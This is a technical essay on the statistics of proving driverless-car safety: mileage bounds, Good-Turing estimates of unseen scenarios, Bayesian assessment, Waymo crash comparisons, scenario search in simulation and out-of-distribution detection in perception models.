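(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After *n* trials without an event, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A trial can be a mile, an hour or a flooded street. The 3 rises to about 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five.

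Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. More frequent events need far less driving. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

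Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Even if those miles had included no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the rate for human drivers.

Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a car really is 20 percent safer than human drivers, its developer would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week. At an assumed 5 million miles a week, reaching 8.8 billion would take about 34 years.

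Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that cars were safe by test driving alone before putting them into service. Operators have since gathered much of their mileage in service, so the public bears some of the risk while they collect the evidence.

The limits are much looser for a single rare condition. In 200 million miles, a fleet would meet a condition that occurs once per million miles about 200 times. If the cars handled it correctly every time, that would rule out failure probabilities above about 1.5 percent. A condition that occurs once per 100 million miles would come up about twice, and handling it correctly both times would only rule out failure probabilities above 78 percent.

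### Many conditions, each of them rare

Such loose limits matter because rare conditions might account for most of the total risk. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two hypothetical cars to show why. Each car encounters one unsafe surprise per million miles and completes a billion miles of testing, after which engineers fix every problem they have seen.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
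|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Practically all | About 1 percent |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Hardly any surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The two cars have the same record before the fixes. For the second car, engineers correct about a thousand different problems and the car becomes 1 percent better. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when events that are each too rare to expect still make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could fail under such a distribution. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more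 than any developer could afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

Koopman's figures are illustrative, and his slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His example also assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others, which may not hold for a learned model. If engineers train the model to slow down for any object it cannot identify, they may deal with thousands of kinds of surprise at once, including kinds nobody has seen. How discouraging the argument is depends largely on how far real fixes generalise in this way, which is an empirical question.

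A test log can help show whether there are few kinds of surprise or many. In a log of 1,000 surprises, each kind appears about ten times if there are few kinds. If there are many, about 990 of the surprises are the only one of their kind.

### The chance that the next encounter is new

The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to turn such one-off entries into a probability. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains the method as estimating the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn of coloured balls will have a colour not yet drawn.

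Let p_x be the probability that an encounter belongs to type *x*. The chance that type *x* is missing from the first *n* encounters and then appears in the next one is p_x(1 − p_x)ⁿ. Adding up all the types gives

P(next is new) = Σ p_x (1 − p_x)ⁿ

Now consider a log of n + 1 encounters and ask how many types it contains exactly once. The single appearance of type *x* could be at any of the n + 1 positions, so the expected number is

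E(types seen once) = (n + 1) · Σ p_x (1 − p_x)ⁿ

The same sum appears in both lines. The probability of something new is therefore the expected number of types seen once, divided by the number of encounters. Engineers have only the *n* encounters already in the log, so they use

P(next is new) ≈ (types seen once) / n

If a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters and 120 types appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is that 120/10,000, or 1.2 percent, of encounters would be of a type not in the log, about one in 83. By Lee and Böhme's bound, using *n* encounters instead of *n* + 1 biases this estimate by at most 0.02 percentage points. Ordinary counting error is larger, roughly 0.2 points either way. Lee and Böhme also searched by computer for better formulas and found some with about 80 percent of the Good-Turing estimate's mean squared error.

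A similar argument covers types that the fleet has seen only a few times. The chance that the next encounter belongs to a type seen exactly once is about twice the number of types seen twice, divided by *n*. If 70 types appear twice in the log, that adds 1.4 percentage points, so 2.6 percent of future encounters would be of a type with at most one earlier example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine learning systems in general, with a threshold for how many examples a system needs before its developers can rely on it. The paper applies the idea to sensing devices, not to driving.

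According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, requires developers to judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is small enough, but provides no metric for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. Good-Turing helps with this judgement by estimating the likelihood of meeting an unknown type, but it doesn't estimate the chance that the car then behaves dangerously, which may be far higher than for familiar types. Similarly, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that a developer can reach 100 percent coverage of some criterion with test scenarios and still not know the probability of a crash per mile.

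The estimate also depends on how engineers sort encounters into types. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling. Any large fleet has seen many towed vehicles, but this encounter may be the only one of its type in the log if the type is "pickup towed backwards at an angle with its wheels turned". Finer categories produce more types seen only once, which raises the estimate until it reaches 100 percent when every encounter is its own type. A figure of 1.2 percent is therefore hard to interpret without the list of types behind it. Engineers should fix the sorting rules before they count, and ideally each type should group encounters that need the same abilities from the car. Sorting software can also hide new types, because if the perception system mistakes an unfamiliar object for an ordinary car, the software will count it as one.

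The derivation also assumes that encounters are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 encounters were with traffic lights that went dark in a single blackout. They add 5,000 to the denominator but only one type to the list. Excluding them doubles the estimate to 2.4 percent.

### Adding what engineers already believe

The rule of three is based only on how far a car has driven. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it is driven. The more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

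Bayesian assessment answers it by starting with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about the accident rate *p* before seeing the data. After *N* miles with accidents on *r* of them, the updated belief is

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) · pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ

The beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b*, is a convenient prior. Its mean is a/(a + b), which becomes (a + r)/(a + b + N) after *r* accidents in *N* miles. The prior acts like a previous record of *a* accidents in a + b miles. A prior equivalent to two accidents in 301 miles has a mean of 0.0066 accidents per mile, and 127 miles without an accident reduce it to 0.0047.

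The prior is the weak point of a Bayesian estimate, because for very rare events even a large fleet's data may hardly change it, and an assessor who starts out optimistic will remain so. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, describes a technique called conservative Bayesian inference that requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states a target rate, how confident they are that the car meets it, and the lowest rate the car could achieve. The method then considers every prior consistent with those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

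For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car causes at most 1 death per 100 million miles. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. In the worst case, the 90 percent sits exactly at the target and the other 10 percent sits just above it, where the car would have been almost as likely to produce the same clean record. Confidence in the target itself stays at 90 percent. For a weaker claim, at most 2 deaths per 100 million miles, the worst case puts the 10 percent just above 2, and the clean record does count against it:

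0.9e⁻¹ / (0.9e⁻¹ + 0.1e⁻²) ≈ 0.96

Confidence in the weaker claim is therefore at least 96 percent. Most of that figure came from the assessor and not from the driving.

Popov objects that this method, like the simpler ones, treats every mile as the same. His alternative divides the operational design domain into operating conditions, such as motorway driving in rain. Each condition has an uncertain accident rate and an uncertain share of the miles. The overall rate is the sum of each condition's rate multiplied by its share. The method uses the data to update both the shares and the rates.

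Accident-free driving can raise a car's expected accident rate if dangerous conditions turn out to be more common than expected. In one of Popov's invented examples, a car has five operating conditions, and the assessor expects the most dangerous one to account for 10 percent of miles. A small fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the most dangerous condition. The expected accident rate in that condition falls from 6.6 to 4.7 per thousand miles, and the rates in the other four fall slightly. But the condition's expected share of miles rises from 10 to about 23 percent. With Popov's parameters, the overall expected rate therefore rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per thousand miles.

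The higher figure is right if those 500 miles were ordinary passenger trips, because they show that customers travel in the dangerous condition more than expected. If test managers sent the cars there on purpose, the new shares are not evidence of future service conditions. Keeping the original shares gives 1.95 per thousand miles, a clear improvement. Popov warns that the mix of conditions in testing may differ from the mix in service, so developers need a separate forecast of where passengers will travel.

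He also assumes that a good record in one condition is no evidence about performance in the others. This is probably too strict, since a detector that works in rain at night may well work in rain by day. The single-rate methods make the opposite mistake by counting a mile in any condition equally towards all of them. A mile in one condition should count as partial evidence about the others, and the assessor must again judge how much.

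### Why disengagements are a weak measure

Crashes are rare enough that researchers have looked for something that happens more often. California requires companies to report disengagements during testing, and Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat each one as a failure of the system, with miles driven in place of hours. Since one car can disengage many times, the natural tool is a recurrent-event model. It estimates an intensity, the expected number of disengagements per mile at each point in a car's history. One common form is the power law,

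intensity(m) = a · b · mᵇ⁻¹

where *m* is the distance driven. This has the same form as the Weibull function for ageing parts, with *b* in place of α. Hong and colleagues are part of a small literature that includes a large analysis of the California data by Min, Hong, King and Meeker (2020) and Bayesian estimates of event rates by Zhao and others.

*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) fits power-law models to disengagements of Waymo test cars in San Francisco that started work between 2019 and 2022. The rate of disengagements that Waymo attributed to software rose at first, then fell markedly after about six months. A power law can only rise or fall throughout, so it fitted these disengagements badly, and the paper makes no forecast from it. Disengagements attributed to perception showed no such improvement. Their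 rate levelled off after about 100 days, and the rate per mile rose in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

These curves are hard to interpret because the California reports do not give software versions. A car's own mileage may also be the wrong variable for software, since an update changes new and old cars on the same day.

Precautionary takeovers inflate the number of disengagements, while a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting the problem produces none unless somebody notices in time. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a crowded city centre will probably report more disengagements even if its software has improved. A company could also lower its count by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the testing more dangerous. Jäger and colleagues found only 14 disengagements in the records of Waymo's driverless cars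 up to February 2024, but this number cannot be compared with those from supervised testing because a driverless car has no test driver to take over.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer in the cities it serves, but its account of the 200 million miles includes no crash counts. Jäger and colleagues, who work for a German consultancy, used public records to make an outside comparison for an earlier period. They counted 21 crashes in 1,240,569 driverless miles in San Francisco up to February 2024. From the written reports, they judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five. On their strictest reading, two of those carried a meaningful risk of injury.

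Their human benchmark comes from ride-hail drivers who covered 5.6 million miles in the same city between 2016 and 2018, on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph. This avoids comparing city robotaxis with national averages that include motorways and country roads. For at-fault crashes, the researchers halved the human rate, reasoning that one driver is usually to blame in a crash between two vehicles. The intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method to their counts.

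| Crashes per million miles | Waymo count | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Ride-hail drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes, whoever caused them | 21 | 16.9 (10.5 to 25.9) | 64.9 |
| Car or driver at fault | 5 | 4.0 (1.3 to 9.4) | 32.4 |
| At fault, with meaningful risk of injury | 2 | 1.6 (0.2 to 5.8) | 5.9 |

Jäger and colleagues conclude that the Waymo cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. For crashes of all kinds, the margin is wide and does not depend on judging who was at fault. The result for injury risk is much weaker, because the upper end of the interval is only just below the human rate, and a third such crash would have raised it to 7.1. The human rate is also uncertain, by about 24 percent either way, because it is based on 66 crashes.

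The data also have limits. Some collision reports did not say whether a test driver was on board, and the researchers counted those crashes as driverless, which raises Waymo's driverless crash count. One of the two ride-hail fleets did not record every crash, which understates the human drivers' crash rate. The driverless miles in the study are less than 1 percent of Waymo's present total, and the cars drove them with older software.

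In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported from its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as Waymo put more of them on the road. The falling rate compares Waymo only with its own past, so it does not by itself show how the cars compare with human drivers.

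These comparisons depend on the choice of baseline. In December 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticised companies for counting only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault, or only insurance claims that were paid, and for comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving. The first row of the table addresses the objection about fault, and the choice of benchmark partly addresses the one about driving conditions. The contributor also objected that a net rate does not show where risk is concentrated, and no choice of baseline can fix that.

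### Failures that come in clusters

A crash rate averaged over all miles estimates how many crashes to expect in future driving of the same kind. It is the right figure for predicting total injuries or judging whether replacing human drivers would reduce them, but it doesn't show how the failures group together.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in 2026 after several incidents, including one in which three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101. Waymo said that its construction-zone encounters there involved no injuries or collisions. They therefore did not add to its crash rate, which kept falling by one newspaper's measure. The department still called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways. Waymo's software can drive most miles safely yet have a serious weakness in one condition.

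Clusters also make the evidence weaker than the mileage suggests. Suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights across a city and 500 robotaxis all drive through it safely. Treating them as 500 independent trials, the rule of three would put the chance of failure below 0.6 percent. But the cars run the same software and face the same unusual event. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two cars, *m* cars provide about as much information as

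m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 cars count as about ten, and the upper limit rises from 0.6 percent to about 26 percent. With perfect correlation, they count as one. A different blackout, at another time of day or with the phone network down as well, would teach the operator more than another hundred cars in the same one.

The Poisson intervals in the table also rely on this assumption of independence. If crashes tended to come in groups of four, the intervals should be about twice as wide. Such grouping probably had little effect on the uncertainty for 21 mostly minor crashes over two years, but it could have a large effect for a fleet of thousands of cars in a single storm.

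Two fleets with the same average number of stalled cars can also present very different dangers. One might have 200 stalls spread over a year, each blocking a lane for a few minutes, while the other has 200 in one evening when fire engines are trying to get through. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing net harm is only a starting point for judging whether the cars are safe enough. An operator can at least report both the average and the largest number of cars affected by any single event.

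### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but operators regularly change both. If Waymo had replaced its software ten times at equal intervals over 200 million miles, the latest version would have driven about 20 million of those miles. With no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the limit for the whole record.

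Miles driven with older software should count only in part as evidence for a new release, because an update usually leaves much of the system unchanged, but a change that fixes one behaviour can damage another. Popov mentions versions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry evidence from one release to the next. These methods still require an argument that the new release is no worse than the old one. That argument has to come from engineering and testing, because the new release has hardly been driven yet.

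A new city changes the mix of conditions even when the software stays the same. Popov notes that a single overall accident rate cannot be carried over to a different environment. The assessor can still reuse separate rates for each condition, as long as the car behaves the same way in that condition in both places, and weight each rate by that condition's share of the miles in the new city, as in the comparison of the dry city and the wet one. The developer can concentrate further road testing on the conditions that have become more important.

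Reweighting works only for conditions already on the list. A log from Phoenix provides no rate for driving between snowbanks, and a Good-Turing estimate from Phoenix that 1.2 percent of encounters will be of new types applies only to further driving in Phoenix. An operator entering a new city can start a fresh log and compare each encounter with the old list. If 50 of the first 1,000 encounters match nothing on it, new types make up about 5 percent of encounters in that city, about four times the old estimate. The operator learns this before the cars have driven enough miles to give a reliable crash rate.

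## Searching for rare conditions before deployment

Operators can learn about new conditions from their own logs only after their cars have entered service. Developers also look for dangerous conditions beforehand, and ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, organises this work by scenario. A scenario is a short stretch of driving with a particular road, weather and set of road users. The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour in the car.

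| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Cones around a parked van, which the car passes correctly in tests | A flooded lane that the car enters in tests |
| Unknown | A parade float that no engineer has considered, but for which the car would stop | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before the Phoenix collisions |

The aim is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Engineers search for the unknown ones, then correct the car's response to make them harmless. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the software as well as the road, so an update can make a harmless scenario hazardous again.

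According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that unknown scenarios add acceptably little risk. Betschinske and colleagues list exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests among the methods the SOTIF standard recommends for unknown scenarios. But the standard doesn't specify how to generate test scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, so developers have had to work that out for themselves.

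### Expert hazard analysis

Experts can start searching for rare conditions before a car exists if they have a description of its functions, its ODD and whatever is known about past accidents. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each function. For the function "read the colour of the traffic light", applying "no" leads them to consider a light that shows no colour. They then ask what could cause this, perhaps a power cut or low sun, and what the car would do next. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from commands such as "proceed" and ask when it would be dangerous for the system to give the command, withhold it, mistime it or keep it up too long.

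*A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) cites work on both methods. They produce a list of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which engineers turn into concrete tests, such as a four-way junction with unlit traffic lights and cross traffic at 50 km/h.

This method can't find a condition that nobody in the group imagines, and it doesn't estimate how often conditions occur. It is also poor at finding errors specific to a particular trained network. Experts can predict that a dark traffic light will cause trouble, but they have little chance of guessing which ordinary European sign a network has failed to learn.

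### Mining driving logs

Driving logs contain events that nobody thought of, along with enormous amounts of uneventful driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Waymo filtered its logs to build a public dataset of difficult scenes. The logs already had automatic labels for objects, their movements and the map. Software applied rules to these labels to find events in categories such as construction, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris, and Google's Gemini model searched for particular unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the software selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept 30 percent of those, or 0.03 percent of the original miles.

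That is roughly one mile in 3,000 for all the categories together. Individual kinds of event may be far rarer, but the group isn't rare for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. About 30 percent of the software's finds were genuine, but the reviewers did not check the other 99.9 percent of the miles, so the number of rare events the software missed there is unknown. Because the rules depend on automatic labels, they could easily miss an object that perception mistook for something ordinary.

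The released dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras. Researchers use it to test models that turn camera images directly into a path. Comparing that path with the one the car actually drove is a poor test in unusual scenes, where several responses may be reasonable. Human raters therefore scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path earns

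s · 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where *s* is the raters' score for a reference path and *d* is the model's deviation from it, divided by the permitted deviation. At higher speeds, the permitted deviation after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A model gets the best result over the three reference paths, averaged over two moments in time, and never less than 4.

The best entry that Xu and colleagues describe scored 7.986, and a lightweight model with three front cameras scored 7.543. One entry came close to the top on distance from the driven path but did much worse with the raters, which supports using a separate score. The minimum score of 4 makes these averages hard to interpret as safety results, because a model that turned right where all the rated paths turned left still received 4. A model that made such an error in 5 percent of scenes and averaged 8.2 in the rest would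 still score 7.99 overall.

### Replayed recordings and closed-loop simulation

The Waymo dataset is an open-loop test, in which the model's decisions don't affect its next input. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video where the traffic doesn't react to you. Suppose a recorded car braked promptly when another vehicle cut in, and new software would brake half a second later. In a replay, the next frame still shows the gap that the original braking created, so the delay never leads to a crash.

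In closed-loop simulation, the software's action moves the simulated car, the simulator calculates new sensor data from the new position, and the software acts again. Ideally, other road users react too. Some simulators let the tested car move freely but keep everyone else on their recorded paths. If the tested car stops where the original car did not, a recorded car may hit it from behind, and the simulator then reports a collision that a real driver might have avoided.

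Good open-loop results don't guarantee good closed-loop driving. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares three driving models with very similar open-loop errors and finds a gap between their open-loop and closed-loop performance. Making the models plan more often did not necessarily close the gap. Closed-loop results can also mislead if the simulated behaviour of other people is unrealistic. For example, an aggressive merge will look safe if simulated drivers always brake to make room.

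### Steering a search towards failures

In a simulator, engineers can vary a scenario thousands of times. They choose which features may change, such as a pedestrian's speed, and set a range for each. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* with a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. They varied when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the hesitation lasted (1 to 3 seconds).

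The search also needs an objective function, which gives each run a score. Theirs was

ρ(x) = min over t of dist(x, t) − 2.5 metres

where *x* stands for the three settings and *dist* is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian at time *t*. A negative score means the car came too close. The score is useful even when no run has failed, because a miss by 3 metres is a better lead than a miss by 10. A steered search runs a batch of tests, keeps the settings with the lowest scores, tries new settings near them and repeats.

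In this experiment, Fremont and colleagues sampled the ranges at random and used the score to sort the results. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 percent were unsafe. The settings that produced these unsafe tests followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

The 2 percent is not a crash rate, because it depends on the ranges the researchers chose. To estimate the failure rate on the road, engineers can weight each failure by how common its settings really are:

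failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failed runs

Here *N* is the total number of runs, *p* is how often the settings occur on the road and *q* is how often the search tried them. If a search tries a dangerous setting 100 times more often than it occurs, each failure at that setting counts as one hundredth of a failure. But *p* is hard to know for rare conditions, and the settings may depend on one another. For example, pedestrians may hesitate less in heavy rain, when the car is also worst at detecting them.

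A parameter search can only find scenarios within its parameters, so varying one pedestrian's timing will never produce a second pedestrian. The search also misses dangers that its objective leaves out. If the objective measures only distance to the pedestrian, the search won't flag a car that stops safely but blocks a fire engine. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* reviewed 159 papers and found that they concentrated on moving road users. Traffic signals, roadworks and weather received less attention, although they cause many of the irregular conditions that have made robotaxis stop or respond incorrectly.

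### Results on unfamiliar scenarios

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how well driving models cope with scenarios missing from their training. It uses 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The 17 kinds of new scenario also include blocked roads and unusual obstacles.

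| Model | Information it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based program | Exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 percent of its original value. The rule-based program did well because the researchers had extended it to cover these scenarios, so its result shows that the routes are drivable but doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better.

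The models had most trouble when they needed a new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In one scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four learned models in the table fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, whose lidar could measure the wall. PlanT 2.0 passed construction sites perfectly until the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. Its score then fell from 100 to 0 because it had learned to change lanes for cones and not for obstacles in general. Better sensors would not have helped, since the model already had the exact position of every object.

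These are research models that learned to drive largely in CARLA, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the numbers apply to real roads. The benchmark is better evidence that testing on familiar scenarios can miss a serious weakness. Like expert analysis, it depends on people to think of the new scenarios.

### Generating scenes with world models

A learned world model is a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. In older simulators, artists built the scenery. Other simulators reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and redraw it from new angles. *Cam2Sim* (2026) applied this approach to camera recordings from one urban drive, and a driving model's behavior in the reconstruction was closer to its behavior on the real road than when it was tested with ordinary simulator graphics. Reconstruction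 works less well when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured those views.

World models can fill in the missing views. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving, starting from a general video model. The model takes an opening image, a text description of conditions such as weather, and a simplified map with boxes for road users, and produces video that responds to the driving software's decisions. An engineer can add an unusual object, such as an uncommon animal, by editing it into the opening image. At first the model handled these edits poorly because the map had no box for the new object, so NVIDIA trained another version with some boxes randomly removed.

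*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. The simulator generates both camera images and lidar data, and engineers control it through text, the road layout and the car's actions. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would sense in that place. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

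A world model can generate a convincing scene, but its output does not include how often that scene occurs. People or a search method must also select which scenes are worth testing. The model could presumably generate a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, but before the Phoenix collisions, someone at Waymo would have had to think of requesting that scene, or a search would have had to find it.

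### Can a simulator contain what its data lack?

The main objection to these searches is that a simulator built from past driving may omit the same conditions as the car's training data. The car would then pass its tests without having been trained or tested on those conditions.

Waymo responds that Genie 3 can produce situations its fleet never encountered because the model was trained on an extremely large and varied set of videos. This is a good answer to concerns about how a scene looks, since there is plenty of video of floods and elephants. Parameter searches can also combine familiar elements in ways that no log contains.

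The reply is weaker for sensor data, because internet video does not show what lidar records over moving floodwater. Waymo says it transfers knowledge from two-dimensional video into lidar output through further training, but if its cars have never recorded a similar flood, it has no real measurement to compare with the result. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely generated data match real data. NVIDIA reports that, across 501 scenes, four versions of driving software ranked in the same order in OmniDreams as in its reconstruction-based simulator. But the test only compared two simulators, and it counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded route, where unfamiliar conditions are least likely to arise.

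A car may also fail to handle a condition that its developer can simulate. Waymo published its simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026. In April, the flooded-road incident led the company to restrict where its cars could drive. Waymo did not state in its announcement how many flood scenes it had simulated or how the car performed in them.

Waymo acknowledges in its account of 200 million miles that driving without a human reveals new situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". This is consistent with the standard's recommendation to test on real roads, but it doesn't show how much simulation misses.

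### Comparing simulated and real failures

Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of their simulated tests on a closed track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Two of the tests had been unsafe in simulation, and the car was unsafe in 5 of their 8 track runs, including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, and the car was safe in 14 of their 15 track runs. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which tests to run on the track, but the sample is small. If the runs are independent, 5 unsafe runs out of 8 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 24 to 91 percent. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

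The individual distances matched less well. In one test, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres on its first run. The researchers also chose the seven tests from a simulation, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal a condition that the simulator lacked. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) addresses the objection more directly, reporting that some failures of a neural network driving a small-scale car appeared only in the physical world.

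Conversely, a car may fail in simulation only because the artificial images are unrealistic. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes writing the failed scenario as a short program, using the program to find matching real recordings, and checking whether the software also fails on those. The method works only if a matching recording exists, which is least likely for the rarest scenarios.

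For average performance, simulation can reduce the amount of real driving that developers need. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run *n* scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and *k* more in simulation alone. If the *n* scenarios turn out to be easier in simulation than the larger set, the method adjusts the real-world estimate to allow for that. With the best adjustment, the variance of the estimate shrinks to

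1 − (k / (k + n)) · ρ²

of its original value, where ρ is now the correlation between simulated and real results. With a very large *k* and a correlation of 0.9, developers need only about a fifth as many real runs. At 0.5 they still need three quarters. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare, extreme outcomes is not the focus of their work. A correlation measured in ordinary traffic might not hold in a flood, and a developer with only two real floods can't check.

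A developer could test the objection more directly by freezing its library of simulated scenarios when it releases new software, then checking whether the library contains the new kinds of failure that the fleet encounters over the following months. If it contained 30 out of 40, the search would have missed a quarter of them. Waymo has the fleet and the simulator needed to calculate such a figure but does not report one in either account. Failures missing from the library would call for a wider search, while failures on the road in scenarios that the car had passed in simulation would suggest that the simulator is inaccurate.

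## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in perception models

Autonomous vehicles will encounter some conditions that no developer has tested. Engineers therefore want the car to recognise, as it drives, when an input is unlike the perception model's training data. The usual method computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The model already produces a confidence measure that could serve as the score, but confidence is often high for objects absent from the training data.

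### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

A classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

"Confidence" usually means the largest of these probabilities. Because they add up to 1 over the known classes, a network trained to recognize only cars, trucks and pedestrians cannot output "none of these". It has to divide all the probability among those three classes, and may assign nearly all of it to one.

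Ordinary training does not prevent a perception model from misclassifying unfamiliar inputs with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. That training does not require the network to learn what separates both from a dog. If a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck.

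Lidar networks also misclassify unfamiliar objects. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network that labelled an armchair standing on the road as road surface. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) put unfamiliar objects on real roads and found that their models tended to assign the objects to known classes with high confidence.

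### Scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which marks an input as unfamiliar if its highest probability is low. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Higher energy means less familiar. The logits in this table are invented.

| Input | Logits for car, truck, pedestrian | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
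| A car | 9, 4, 2 | 99.2% | −9.01 |
| An armchair | 5, 0, −2 | 99.2% | −5.01 |

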